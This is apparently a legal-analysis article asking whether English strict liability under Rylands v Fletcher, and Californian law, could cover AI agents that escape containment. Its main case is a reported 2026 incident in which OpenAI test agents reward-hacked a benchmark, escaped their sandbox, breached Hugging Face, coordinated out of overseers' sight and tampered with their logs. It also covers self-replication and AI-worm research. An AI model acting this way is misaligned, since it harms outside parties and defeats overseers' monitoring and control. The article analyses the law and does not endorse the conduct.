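# Strict Liability for Dangerous Escapes and AI Agents That Act Beyond Their Intended Scope

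## The rule in Rylands v Fletcher and the AI failures tested against it

The rule in Rylands v Fletcher is part of the common law, the judge-made law that England shares with many of its former colonies. It makes a person who keeps a dangerous thing on land pay for the damage if the thing escapes, even if nobody can show that the person was careless. The rule is named after a dispute over a flooded coal mine, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1868. Since then, claimants have used it mostly against keepers of water, chemicals, gas and fuel. In August 2026, the UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* compared the case with a new kind of accident, in which AI systems under test at OpenAI escaped and broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face.

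### The reservoir and the mine

In 1860 John Rylands had an engineer and a contractor build a reservoir on land near his cotton mill in Lancashire to supply it with water. The site was above disused coal workings, which consisted of five vertical shafts filled with soil and rubbish and some horizontal passages that joined them. Thomas Fletcher, who ran a colliery nearby, had dug into the same passages while following his coal seams, so the old workings now connected the bed of the reservoir to his mine. On 11 December 1860, soon after the reservoir began to fill, the weight of the water broke through the shafts. The water ran along the old workings and flooded the colliery, causing £937 of damage.

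According to Lord Cairns in the House of Lords' judgment in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the engineer and the contractor seem to have noticed the filled-up shafts but did not take the care they might have taken. Rylands himself was not careless, since he had no part in the works and knew of no weakness in them. The first judges to consider the point held that he was not liable for his contractors' mistakes, so Fletcher could recover from him only on some ground other than fault.

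Fletcher lost in the Court of Exchequer but won on appeal in the Exchequer Chamber in 1866. Between the flood and that appeal, Dale Dyke, a large municipal reservoir, burst and killed 238 people. The UK Human Rights Blog, drawing on the legal historian A.W.B. Simpson, suggests that such disasters influenced the judges' view of the fairly modest private pond in this case.

Mr Justice Blackburn (Blackburn J) gave the judgment and framed the rule to cover far more than reservoirs. A person who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land and keeps there "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" does so at his peril, and if it escapes he is, on the face of it, answerable for all the damage that naturally follows. He can excuse himself by showing that the escape was the claimant's own fault, or perhaps that it was an act of God (a natural event beyond human control). Blackburn J's examples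 were a neighbour's cattle eating the corn, filth from a neighbour's privy getting into the cellar, and fumes drifting over from an alkali works. In each, the keeper had brought in something that was harmless while it stayed on his land, and he knew that it would do harm if it escaped.

Two years later the House of Lords agreed, and Lord Cairns distinguished between natural and non-natural uses of land. If water had gathered on the land in the course of its "natural user" and run down into the mine, Fletcher could not have complained, and it would have been up to him to put up a barrier. Rylands was liable because he had put the land to "a non-natural use" by bringing in water that was not there before. Two earlier mining cases illustrate the distinction. In *Smith v Kenrick*, the owner of an upper mine was not liable when water flowed into the mine below after he had removed all his coal.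 In *Baird v Williamson*, the upper owner pumped up extra water to work his own mine, and he was liable for the water that reached his neighbour's mine even though he had not been negligent. Lord Cairns therefore seems to have meant little more than "artificial" by "non-natural", though later judges read much more into the word.

Lord Cranworth, the only other judge to give an opinion, said more bluntly that the keeper is responsible "however careful he may have been", and that the question is whether his acts caused the damage.

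### Strict liability and negligence

Lord Cranworth was describing strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even if the defendant took reasonable care. Liability for accidents ordinarily rests on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that the claimant must normally prove. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the English position, a claimant in negligence must establish that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of the required standard, and by doing so caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss. Under the rule in Rylands v Fletcher, the standard of care is irrelevant, so proving that every precaution was in place does not help the defendant.

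In March 2026 the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from a number of Commonwealth countries, restated the justification for the rule in *Rubis Bahamas Ltd v Lillian Antoinette Russell*, a case about fuel that leaked from a petrol station. On the court's reasoning, someone who keeps an abnormally dangerous thing exposes the people nearby to a danger they did nothing to create, so the keeper should bear the cost if the danger comes about. The keeper may carry on with the activity but must pay if the thing escapes.

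The difference between strict liability and negligence could decide the case for a person harmed by an AI system. Suppose a program gets out of an AI company's laboratory and wrecks a hospital's records. In negligence, the hospital must show that the laboratory failed to do something a careful laboratory would have done. It must find out how the engineers had isolated the test machines, what risks earlier tests had revealed, and whether anyone was watching, but the laboratory holds all of that information. Even the developer may be unable to explain why the model, the trained program at the core of the system, took a particular step, because its behaviour comes from an enormous set of numbers that no person wrote by hand.

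People who live near fuel tanks face a milder form of the same problem. The Privy Council observed that they cannot know what precautions the company took or how these compared with industry practice. It also repeated Lord Walker's remark in an earlier case that it is no answer to say a negligence claim would have reached the same result, because that ignores what is required to bring one against a powerful company.

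Even under strict liability, the claimant must show that the thing in question came from the defendant and caused the damage. The Privy Council sent the fuel case back for a further hearing because no court had properly found that the fuel ever reached the claimant's land. This may be hard to prove with AI too. In July 2026 the government-backed UK Jurisdiction Taskforce issued *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of the law written by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. They warned of "liability gaps" where nobody can prove what an autonomous system's decision caused, the Law Gazette reported.

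How much a victim loses by having to rely on negligence is debatable. English judges can draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records, as A&O Shearman note in their summary of the statement, and experts can rerun a system with different inputs or safeguards to see what would have changed. The UK Human Rights Blog accepts that the opacity of AI is a reason for strict liability but doubts that the courts will extend the old rule, since most incidents reported so far could support a claim in negligence. That reasoning seems right for a victim that is a technology company with its own logs and engineers, but it is much less convincing for the hospital.

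### Three limits, and where the rule stands

Later courts narrowed the rule in three ways, each covered in its own section below. First, the dangerous thing must escape, meaning that it moves from a place the defendant occupies or controls to a place outside it. Second, the use of the land must be non-natural, which now means special and exceptionally dangerous rather than ordinary. Third, the kind of damage, such as polluted water, must have been reasonably foreseeable, even if the way it came about was not.

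The rule has fared differently from country to country, as the Privy Council recounts:

- England: the House of Lords narrowed the rule but kept it alive, in *Cambridge Water* (1994), and again in *Transco* (2003).
- Canada: the rule is in force, and a leading textbook calls it "alive and well".
- New Zealand: it remains part of the common law.
- Australia: the High Court discarded it in 1994.
- United States: it grew into a general rule of strict liability for physical harm from abnormally dangerous activities.

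### AI agents and how they get out

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running code or using websites. A person sets the goal, and the agent works through the steps with little further help. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model, and the deployer, often a different party, is the person or company that puts it to use.

Training produces a set of numbers known as the weights. They are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can run a copy of the model on suitable hardware. Unlike an escape of water, copying the files leaves the original where it was. The Privy Council also described the rule as protecting against physical damage by "a tangible thing which escapes from land", and numbers sent over a cable do not easily fit that description.

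Before releasing a model, developers test what it can do, including whether it can break into computers. They run these tests in a test environment, or sandbox, which is a set of machines with no internet access. In the case the UK Human Rights Blog describes, the one exception was an internal system that let in the software the tests needed. Exfiltration means moving a model's weights, or other data, to a machine that their keeper does not control. Self-propagation means a program copying itself from machine to machine without a person directing each step. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as having replicated itself only when the weights, the application code and the software environment are all in place elsewhere and work together.

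Safety researchers call most of these events "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves that term for systems that come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. A person can sue over much less, since an agent that is out of control for one afternoon before its developer shuts it down can still leave that person with costs.

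### Four scenarios

The sections that follow test each legal limit against the same four failures.

In Scenario 1, a break-out under test, agents escape a developer's sandbox and break into another company's computers. The best-known instance is the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which, by OpenAI's own account, its models got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) tabulates further incidents from that year, most of them during evaluations, including one in June involving an OpenAI agent and an Australian statistics portal.

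In scenario 2 a model copies its weights to an outside machine and keeps running there, so switching off the original no longer stops it. The evidence here is thinner and has changed quickly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to the middle of 2025. Only two dealt with replication, their findings conflicted, and the review rated the evidence "speculative". In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that current systems could not combine the necessary abilities over long periods in real-world settings. Three months later *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported tests in which models broke into other machines and installed working copies of themselves, which then did the same.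 The researchers had instructed the models to do this, so the tests show that models can replicate but not whether they would try it unasked. The dates may matter to a court as much as the findings, because what a developer ought to have foreseen changed between January and June 2026.

Scenario 3 extends the copying to an agent that spreads across many machines, with each copy making more. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an AI-driven program that, once released from a single machine, spread by itself through an isolated test network. No one can stop such a program at a single point. The developer is also further removed from the harm, because later victims are infected from earlier victims' computers.

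In scenario 4, a company deploys an agent to its customers, and the agent causes a kind of harm that nobody had identified beforehand. Nothing escapes, because the agent works where it is supposed to work. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on accident law for agents, mentions personal agents that allegedly committed their users to large sponsorship payments, and others that published damaging material without anyone reviewing it. These examples only approximate scenario 4, because a harm already described in a law paper is no longer unidentified.

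The rule in Rylands appeals to anyone worried about AI accidents that ordinary care would not prevent, because Rylands had to pay even though he had not been careless. But the rule covers only foreseeable kinds of damage, which may make it a poor fit for the newest AI failures. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that dynamite, though highly dangerous, does its harm within predictable bounds, whereas AI may not. If a failure is so strange that no reasonable developer would have guarded against it, a negligence claim would fail, and a Rylands claim may fail for the same reason. The first victim would then recover nothing, while later victims would have a better claim because the first accident would put every developer on notice.

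## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the lawsuits that followed

Hugging Face, which runs an online repository of AI models and datasets, may turn out to be a first victim of this kind. OpenAI called the July 2026 breach unprecedented, while California's Attorney General has told a court that it was "entirely foreseeable". So far, only the Attorney General and some non-profit groups have sued over the breach. They mainly want court orders that would change how OpenAI works, and none is seeking compensation for Hugging Face.

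### The test and the attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack by giving them the problems in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts this from two reports of 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, and METR and Redwood Research, independent research firms that OpenAI had asked to review the episode, wrote the other.

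The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and an internal research prototype, which led the effort. Both ran without the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public products. A filter that blocks hacking would hide the ability that the test measures, but leaving the safeguards off meant that only containment and monitoring protected outsiders.

The people who built ExploitGym suspected that some of its problems were too hard for anyone to solve. OpenAI gave the agents a lot of time and, in some runs, far more computing effort than its customers can get. According to its report, the models concluded that certain tasks were impossible, and this appears to have led them to cheat. METR and Redwood counted 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages through a channel OpenAI had not approved, 700 of which joined the attack. The agents got out of the test environment,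 reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's servers.

METR and Redwood read the transcripts and found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce an answer to any of the problems, but they had no way to make the scorer accept answers that they had reached by cheating. Early press coverage gave a simpler motive, and Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that the agents had gone to steal the answers to the test. The agents also tampered with the logs of their own actions.

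Researchers call this problem reward hacking, which means that a model finds a way to score well that its trainers never intended. OpenAI describes fighting it as a constant effort, so it could hardly tell a court that cheating by its models was unheard of. It could still argue that nobody expected hundreds of agents to cheat by attacking another company. Whether a judge finds the breach foreseeable may depend on whether the judge describes it as cheating in general or as this specific kind of attack.

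Forlini gives most of the dates. Constantin (2026) describes the attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*.

- May: the activity that led to the breach begins, and OpenAI's agents attack RubyGems.
- 8 July: the main attack begins. It peaks between 11 and 13 July.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in.
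- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in has affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: an internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible.
- 21 July: OpenAI says so publicly.

Accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives six days, while the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives roughly two and a half. The figures probably differ because the first covers the whole period from 8 to 13 July and the second covers only the peak.

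### The damage, and what OpenAI knew

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), one of the groups now suing, alleges that the agents stole credentials, uploaded malicious files and reached parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the systems that run its live service (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Hugging Face initially reported tens of thousands of automated actions. Investigators recovered about 17,600, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026).

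OpenAI's agents have entered other computers too. The Attorney General lists databases of widely used code, public information websites, foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, and OpenAI's own network, where a group of agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. He says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

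The cost to Hugging Face is much less clear. The only large sum in the news comes from the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. That figure does not measure a loss. A court awarding damages would want bills and records, such as those for staff time spent tracing the intrusion or for any servers that the company had to rebuild.

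By OpenAI's own account, its monitoring never alerted the researchers running the test, and a week passed before the company knew what its agents had done. The Attorney General relies on OpenAI's statement that it became aware only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's report gives a slightly different chronology, in which an internal alert on 19 July led the company to its own agents. Both accounts could be true if Hugging Face's announcement revealed the attack but not who was behind it.

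Whether OpenAI had earlier warnings is more contested. The Attorney General alleges that, in the weeks before the breach, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also reports that unintended communication among the agents rose sharply during training. Courts are wary of hindsight, since a signal that looks obvious after an accident may have been one of thousands at the time. The RubyGems attack would be powerful evidence if OpenAI had known of it in May, but it came to light only after July.

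Evidence about the general danger is easier to find. The Attorney General points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI also knew that it was testing models for the ability to carry out such attacks, with the usual protections turned off.

### The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

LASST, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful or unfair business practices. A claimant can show that a practice is unlawful by pointing to a breach of another statute, and LASST cites the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, the state's anti-hacking law.

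A private claimant can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having been hacked itself, but it must have lost money or property. LASST says that it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a loss of that type in *California Medical Association v Aetna* (2023), provided that the organisation spent the resources on responding to the practice and not on the lawsuit itself. Private claimants cannot recover damages under this law, and LASST does not ask for any.

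The harder part of LASST's case is showing knowledge. The anti-hacking statute mostly punishes people who "knowingly" enter a computer without permission or cause someone else to. LASST alleges that the agents themselves knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused them to do so "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one already suspects.

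To accept the first allegation, a court would have to treat a program as legally capable of knowledge and then attribute that knowledge to the company, which would be a large step. The second allegation is more conventional. LASST supports it with OpenAI's decisions to switch off the cyber safeguards and to set the agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. Actual knowledge looks difficult to prove, because OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 17 July whether its own data was safe, which suggests that it did not know it was the attacker. LASST might still prove wilful blindness if internal messages show that somebody noticed the early signs and chose not to look further.

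LASST asks for an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, and from engaging in unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, hopes the order would push the industry to change how it develops models. The ban on unauthorised access might do less than he hopes. If another group of agents broke out and OpenAI again learned of it a week later, the company could argue that it had not acted knowingly. The ban on unfair practices is broader, but a court may find it too vague to enforce.

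OpenAI responded that it had treated the breach as a serious incident and taken action, but that the lawsuit is "completely without merit". As of early December 2026, no ruling in the case has been reported.

On 12 November Whitmer joined the lawyers for four other non-profits in a wider suit under the same law, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings at length, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The claimants also allege that no reliable method exists for controlling these systems. A lawyer would collect facts like these to argue that an activity is abnormally dangerous, but this suit is for unfair competition and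 seeks only an injunction.

### Civil Code section 1714.46

LASST also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which legislators wrote with autonomous AI in mind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it into law in 2025 as Assembly Bill 316. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

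In a case about the breach, OpenAI therefore could not defend itself by arguing that the agents chose to attack Hugging Face without any person telling them to. Without the section, a developer might have argued that the agent's decision was an independent cause that broke the link between the developer's conduct and the harm, as defendants sometimes argue about a stranger's deliberate act.

The section removes one defence but does not create a new right to sue. A claimant must still prove every part of a cause of action, such as negligence or a breach of the anti-hacking statute. The section also expressly lets the defendant raise other defences and bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. OpenAI could argue, for example, that another intruder did part of the damage or that Hugging Face's weak security contributed to it.

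The section may turn out to be weakest on foreseeability. It bars a developer from arguing that the model acted on its own, but the developer can still argue that no reasonable developer would have predicted what the model did. Its evidence might be that the model acted without instructions and in a way that nobody had seen before, which are nearly the same facts it would have used for the barred argument. Judges will have to decide how far a defendant may use those facts to show that the model's actions were unforeseeable, and nobody can be sure how much they will allow.

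The section therefore helps most when the claimant can already show that the developer was careless or knew of the danger. It does little for the victim in Scenario 4, where the kind of harm is new. A developer sued in negligence can also still argue that it took every reasonable precaution.

### The Attorney General's suit and public nuisance

On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the same court on behalf of the people of California. His complaint relies on the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance.

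The unfair-competition claim is partly about deception. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but continued them despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. This allegation depends on what OpenAI said and what it was doing at the time, not on the harm to Hugging Face.

Public nuisance has more to do with the danger itself. Under California law, a nuisance includes anything that injures health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property, and it is public when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The traditional examples are blocked roads and foul-smelling factories. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.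 *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state fears agents could interfere with power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions.

A state suing for public nuisance does not have to wait for a disaster or show that it owned any of the damaged computers, and a court can order the defendant to remove the danger at its source. Californian courts have also applied public nuisance well beyond blocked roads and bad smells. In *People v ConAgra* (2017) the state's Court of Appeal held paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was poisonous. An order would be easier to carry out against OpenAI, which still controls its own tests, than it was against those companies, which had sold the paint decades earlier.

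The state faces two serious difficulties. First, the harm so far has fallen on a modest number of organisations, so the state has to persuade the court that a risk to everyone already interferes with the rights of the public. Second, judges are reluctant to let nuisance become a general law governing dangerous businesses. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it saw no limit to a nuisance theory that covered lawful products. That ruling does not bind Californian judges, but OpenAI's lawyers will surely cite it.

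Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a defendant can be liable for a public nuisance if it acted intentionally, negligently or recklessly, or if it carried on an abnormally dangerous activity. The last ground would allow strict liability, but Bonta has built his case on fault. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and failed to watch them. He wants the breach to look predictable, because a company is much easier to condemn for ignoring a predictable danger. This theory offers no remedy for a failure that a careful developer would not have foreseen.

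The complaint asks for abatement (an order to end the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he challenges, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Barmann writes that the state is also seeking damages, though the complaint's title does not mention them. Penalties and forfeited profits would not repay Hugging Face for its losses.

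OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the breach. His first point could hurt OpenAI as much as it helps, because a danger known to every major lab is foreseeable. As of early December 2026, no ruling has been reported in this case or LASST's.

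Bonta had already tried to get the facts through subpoenas. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced the latest one at the end of September. He now complains that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A private claimant whose suit survives the early stages can ask the court to order disclosure.

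Florida had sued OpenAI for public nuisance before the breach, in a complaint of 1 June 2026 about ChatGPT's safety for the public. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among the other claims. In a suit over a consumer product, strict liability ordinarily means liability for a defective product, a separate doctrine from liability for an abnormally dangerous activity. After the breach, fifteen other attorneys general, including Florida's, wrote to OpenAI and demanded that it stop the testing until it could show that it was safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* mentions possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy statutes.

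### What Hugging Face would need to recover damages

Neither LASST nor the Attorney General has pleaded strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity. The Attorney General sued only under the two statutes, and the claims that Constantin and Lotz describe in LASST's suit are also statutory. This is not very surprising, because strict liability is mainly a way for an injured party to obtain compensation, and the injured party has not sued.

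If Hugging Face did sue, it could rely on the anti-hacking statute, which gives the owner of a computer a right to damages, including the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered or deleted anything. But it would face the same problem as LASST, since it would have to show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

A negligence claim avoids that problem because it would depend largely on whether OpenAI's containment and monitoring were good enough. OpenAI's late discovery of the attack, which helps it defeat a claim of knowing access, would count against it here as evidence of inadequate monitoring. Hugging Face also has technical evidence that most victims would lack, and it published its own account of the attack in July.

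Hugging Face's main obstacle in negligence may be the type of loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak but had suffered no injury or property damage. Plaintiffs generally cannot recover such pure economic loss in negligence. Hugging Face would argue that the agents interfered with its own servers and files, which puts it in a stronger position than a business that lost only income. Its claim would be weaker for lost reputation or for stolen information that remained intact on its machines.

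A private claimant can also sue in public nuisance, but only if it has suffered a special injury, different in kind from that of the general public. Hugging Face could probably show this, since the agents attacked its servers and most other people have faced only a risk. It would still have to prove that a public nuisance existed, and would face the same difficulties as the Attorney General in doing so.

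In a strict liability claim, OpenAI's knowledge and precautions would be irrelevant. Hugging Face would need to prove that the agents came from OpenAI, which OpenAI has admitted, and that they caused a recoverable loss. It would also have to convince a California court that testing AI agents on hacking tasks with the safeguards off belongs in the same legal category as blasting with explosives. An English court would first have to decide whether agents that reach another company's servers through a network have "escaped".

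## Read v Lyons and Gore v Stannard: what counts as an escape

Blackburn J did not need to define "escape" in 1866, because the water had plainly run from Rylands's reservoir into Fletcher's mine. The definition that English courts still use comes from Read v Lyons, a case about an explosion in a munitions factory. It is narrower than the definition an engineer would use for an AI agent that has got out of its sandbox.

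### The shell that exploded inside the factory

In August 1942, a shell exploded at a factory where J. Lyons & Co. made high-explosive shells for the government. The explosion killed one man and injured others, including Norah Read, who worked there as an inspector for the Ministry of Supply. She did not allege negligence. According to Lloyd's Law Reports' *Read v. J. Lyons & Co., Ltd* (1946), she argued that a maker of such shells is strictly liable if they explode and injure anyone on or off the premises. The trial judge agreed with her, but the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords did not.

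Viscount Simon's definition requires the thing to leave land that the defendant occupies or controls. The shell exploded inside the factory, so nothing had escaped. The case summary *Read v J Lyons and Co Ltd* states that, as a result, no claim under the rule can arise from events that take place wholly on one occupier's land.

Someone on the road outside, hit by a fragment of the same shell, would have satisfied this test. Read was nearer to the danger and had done nothing to create it, but she had no claim. The difference comes from the rule's connection with land. In the House of Lords' *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), Lord Bingham treated the rule as a branch of private nuisance, which protects occupiers of land from interference by their neighbours. On that view, the thing must pass "from one tenement to another", or from one separately held property to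 the next.

Lord Scott applied the test even more strictly in the same case. Water from a council's pipe had washed away part of an embankment and left Transco's gas main unsupported. The council owned the embankment, so in Lord Scott's view the water had never escaped. Elleray (2016) notes in *Fire Damage to Property and the Non-negligent Defendant* that he was the only one of the five judges to make this point.

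For an AI company, this means that an agent that gets out of a sandbox has not escaped in law unless it also gets beyond the company's own systems. OpenAI's agents did not escape in this sense when they obtained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own network, and a contractor who lost work on that network would be in the same position as Norah Read. Lord Scott's reasoning would extend this to the customers of developers that rent out storage and computing power. If an agent under test at Google erased files that a customer kept in one of Google's data centres, those files would be much like Transco's gas main, which was someone else's property on the defendant's land.

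### The tyres that stayed behind

Mark Stannard sold and fitted tyres on a trading estate in Hereford. He kept about 3,000 of them, some on racks and others piled in tall "chimneys", including along the wall between his premises and Robert Gore's. One evening in February 2008 an electrical fault started a fire in Stannard's workshop. In *Gore v Stannard (trading as Wyvern Tyres)* (2012), the Court of Appeal set out the trial judge's findings that tyres do not catch fire easily, but once alight they burn fast and are hard to put out. Ten fire engines came, but the fire destroyed both units. The judge decided that Stannard had not been negligent but was liable under *Rylands*.

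The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Stannard had brought tyres onto his land, but only the fire escaped, and he had not brought it there. *Why is the Law of Fire like a student fridge?* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2012) explains that strict liability applies to the escape of things that a person collects on land, so a claimant must show that the defendant brought in the thing that escaped.

The three judges disagreed about how much room this left for fire claims. Lord Justice Ward thought they could still succeed, though rarely. In *Jones v Festiniog Railway* (1868), Blackburn J himself had held a railway liable when sparks from its steam engine set light to a haystack, although the engine never left the railway's land. Lord Justice Ward explained this case on the basis that the sparks were "an essential part of the machine". Lord Justice Etherton thought that *Transco* had left no scope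 for the reasoning in *Jones*. In case he was wrong, he added that the stored material would at least have to be likely to catch or cause a fire that would spread, and that tyres were not. Lord Justice Lewison took the narrowest view, that the rule covered only fires the occupier had deliberately lit or brought onto the land. He thought no extension of it could be justified after the recent House of Lords decisions.

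The Supreme Court refused permission to appeal, so *Gore* stands. The Privy Council remarked in 2026 that some might find the distinction between the fire and the tyres "too subtle", but did not have to decide the point.

### Agents that stay put and copies that leave

Liability Risk and Insurance's *Rylands v Fletcher strict liability rule* advises that, after *Gore*, courts have to look closely at exactly which "thing" is said to have escaped. With an AI agent, the thing could be the weights, the running program, or the commands the program sends to other computers.

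In Scenario 1, the break-out under test, the weights need not leave the developer's machines. The model runs there and produces text, other software turns the text into commands, and another computer receives them over the network and carries them out. Accounts of the Hugging Face breach describe stolen credentials and uploaded files, not weights that left OpenAI. A developer would rely on *Gore* to argue that the model it kept had stayed where it was, and that only something the model produced had left.

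The claimant's best answer is the railway case. If sparks are an essential part of a steam engine, commands are even more essential to an agent, which can do nothing without sending them. Lord Justice Lewison's version of the rule, though narrow, also helps the claimant. A developer starts each test run on purpose, and so is more like someone who lights a bonfire than like Stannard, who had not lit the fire in his workshop. Lord Justice Etherton thought the railway case no longer represents the law, but a court could prefer Lord Justice Ward's explanation, under which the case still stands.

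In Scenario 2, a copy of the weights is on an outside machine, but the original has not moved. A developer could therefore argue that nothing escaped and that a new set of numbers was created elsewhere.

This argument is weak, because fire spreads in much the same way. The flames next door are new and the first fire goes on burning, yet the judges in *Gore* readily accepted that the fire had escaped. The claim failed because Stannard had not brought the fire onto his land. A developer, by contrast, made the weights for its own purposes and stored them on its machines, and the copy is identical to them. Viscount Simon's test also fits a copied model well, since a copy running on a stranger's computer is plainly outside the developer's control. An agent that sends commands while staying on the developer's servers is a harder case, because the developer could still shut it down.

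Scenario 3, in which each copy makes more copies, adds little to the question of escape, because the program escapes when it first leaves its keeper's machines. Later victims would have to show that this first escape caused their losses, a question courts have faced with animal diseases.

### Electric current and the "tangible thing"

All of this assumes that a computer program can escape. The nearest precedents are from the early years of electric power, when judges had to decide whether a rule about water and cattle applied to electric current, which, like software, is intangible.

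In *National Telephone v Baker* (1893), an electric tramway in Leeds let its current return through the ground, and some of it entered the telephone company's lines and disturbed calls. Mr Justice Kekewich held that a person who creates a current and discharges it into the earth beyond his control is as responsible for the damage as if he had discharged a stream of water. The telephone company still lost, because Parliament had authorised the tramway to use electricity.

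The Privy Council considered a similar complaint in *Eastern and South African Telegraph v Cape Town Tramways* (1902), where current from the trams had interfered with messages on an undersea telegraph cable. The judges accepted that the rule could apply to electricity, which in such quantities can injure people and property if uncontrolled. But the current had only disturbed the signals, without damaging the cable, and it did so only because the telegraph company's equipment was so delicate. The judges held that a person cannot increase a neighbour's liability by putting his own property to a special use.

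Neither claimant recovered damages, so the judges' remarks about electricity carry less weight than they would if a defendant had been held liable. The remarks still help a person harmed by an AI agent, because they show that the thing that escapes need not be a tangible object, and code also travels between computers as pulses of electricity or light.

The comparison fails because the harm happens differently. A strong current does damage through its physical force, whereas a command does damage when the computer that receives it executes it. An instruction to erase a hospital's records need carry no more energy than an ordinary email. A developer could also use the 1902 decision against the claimant, by arguing that a server with a security flaw is like the delicate cable, since the same signals would not have harmed a better-protected machine. That argument would probably fail today. Networked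 computers are an ordinary part of business, and in *Network Rail v Morris* (2004), a nuisance case about railway equipment that interfered with a recording studio, the Court of Appeal replaced the old idea of unusual sensitivity with the question of whether the harm was foreseeable.

A more recent obstacle is the Privy Council's sentence about "a tangible thing which escapes from land", which, read literally, excludes weights and commands.

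There are good reasons not to read the sentence that way. The case was about leaked petrol, which is tangible, and the judges were not deciding what to do about electricity. They wrote the sentence to contrast the rule with the law of nuisance, which deals with continuing interference such as noise and smells. They also did not say that the 1902 decision was wrong. Privy Council decisions do not normally bind English courts, but a trial judge facing a novel AI claim would still find it hard to ignore a sentence from five of the most senior judges in the country.

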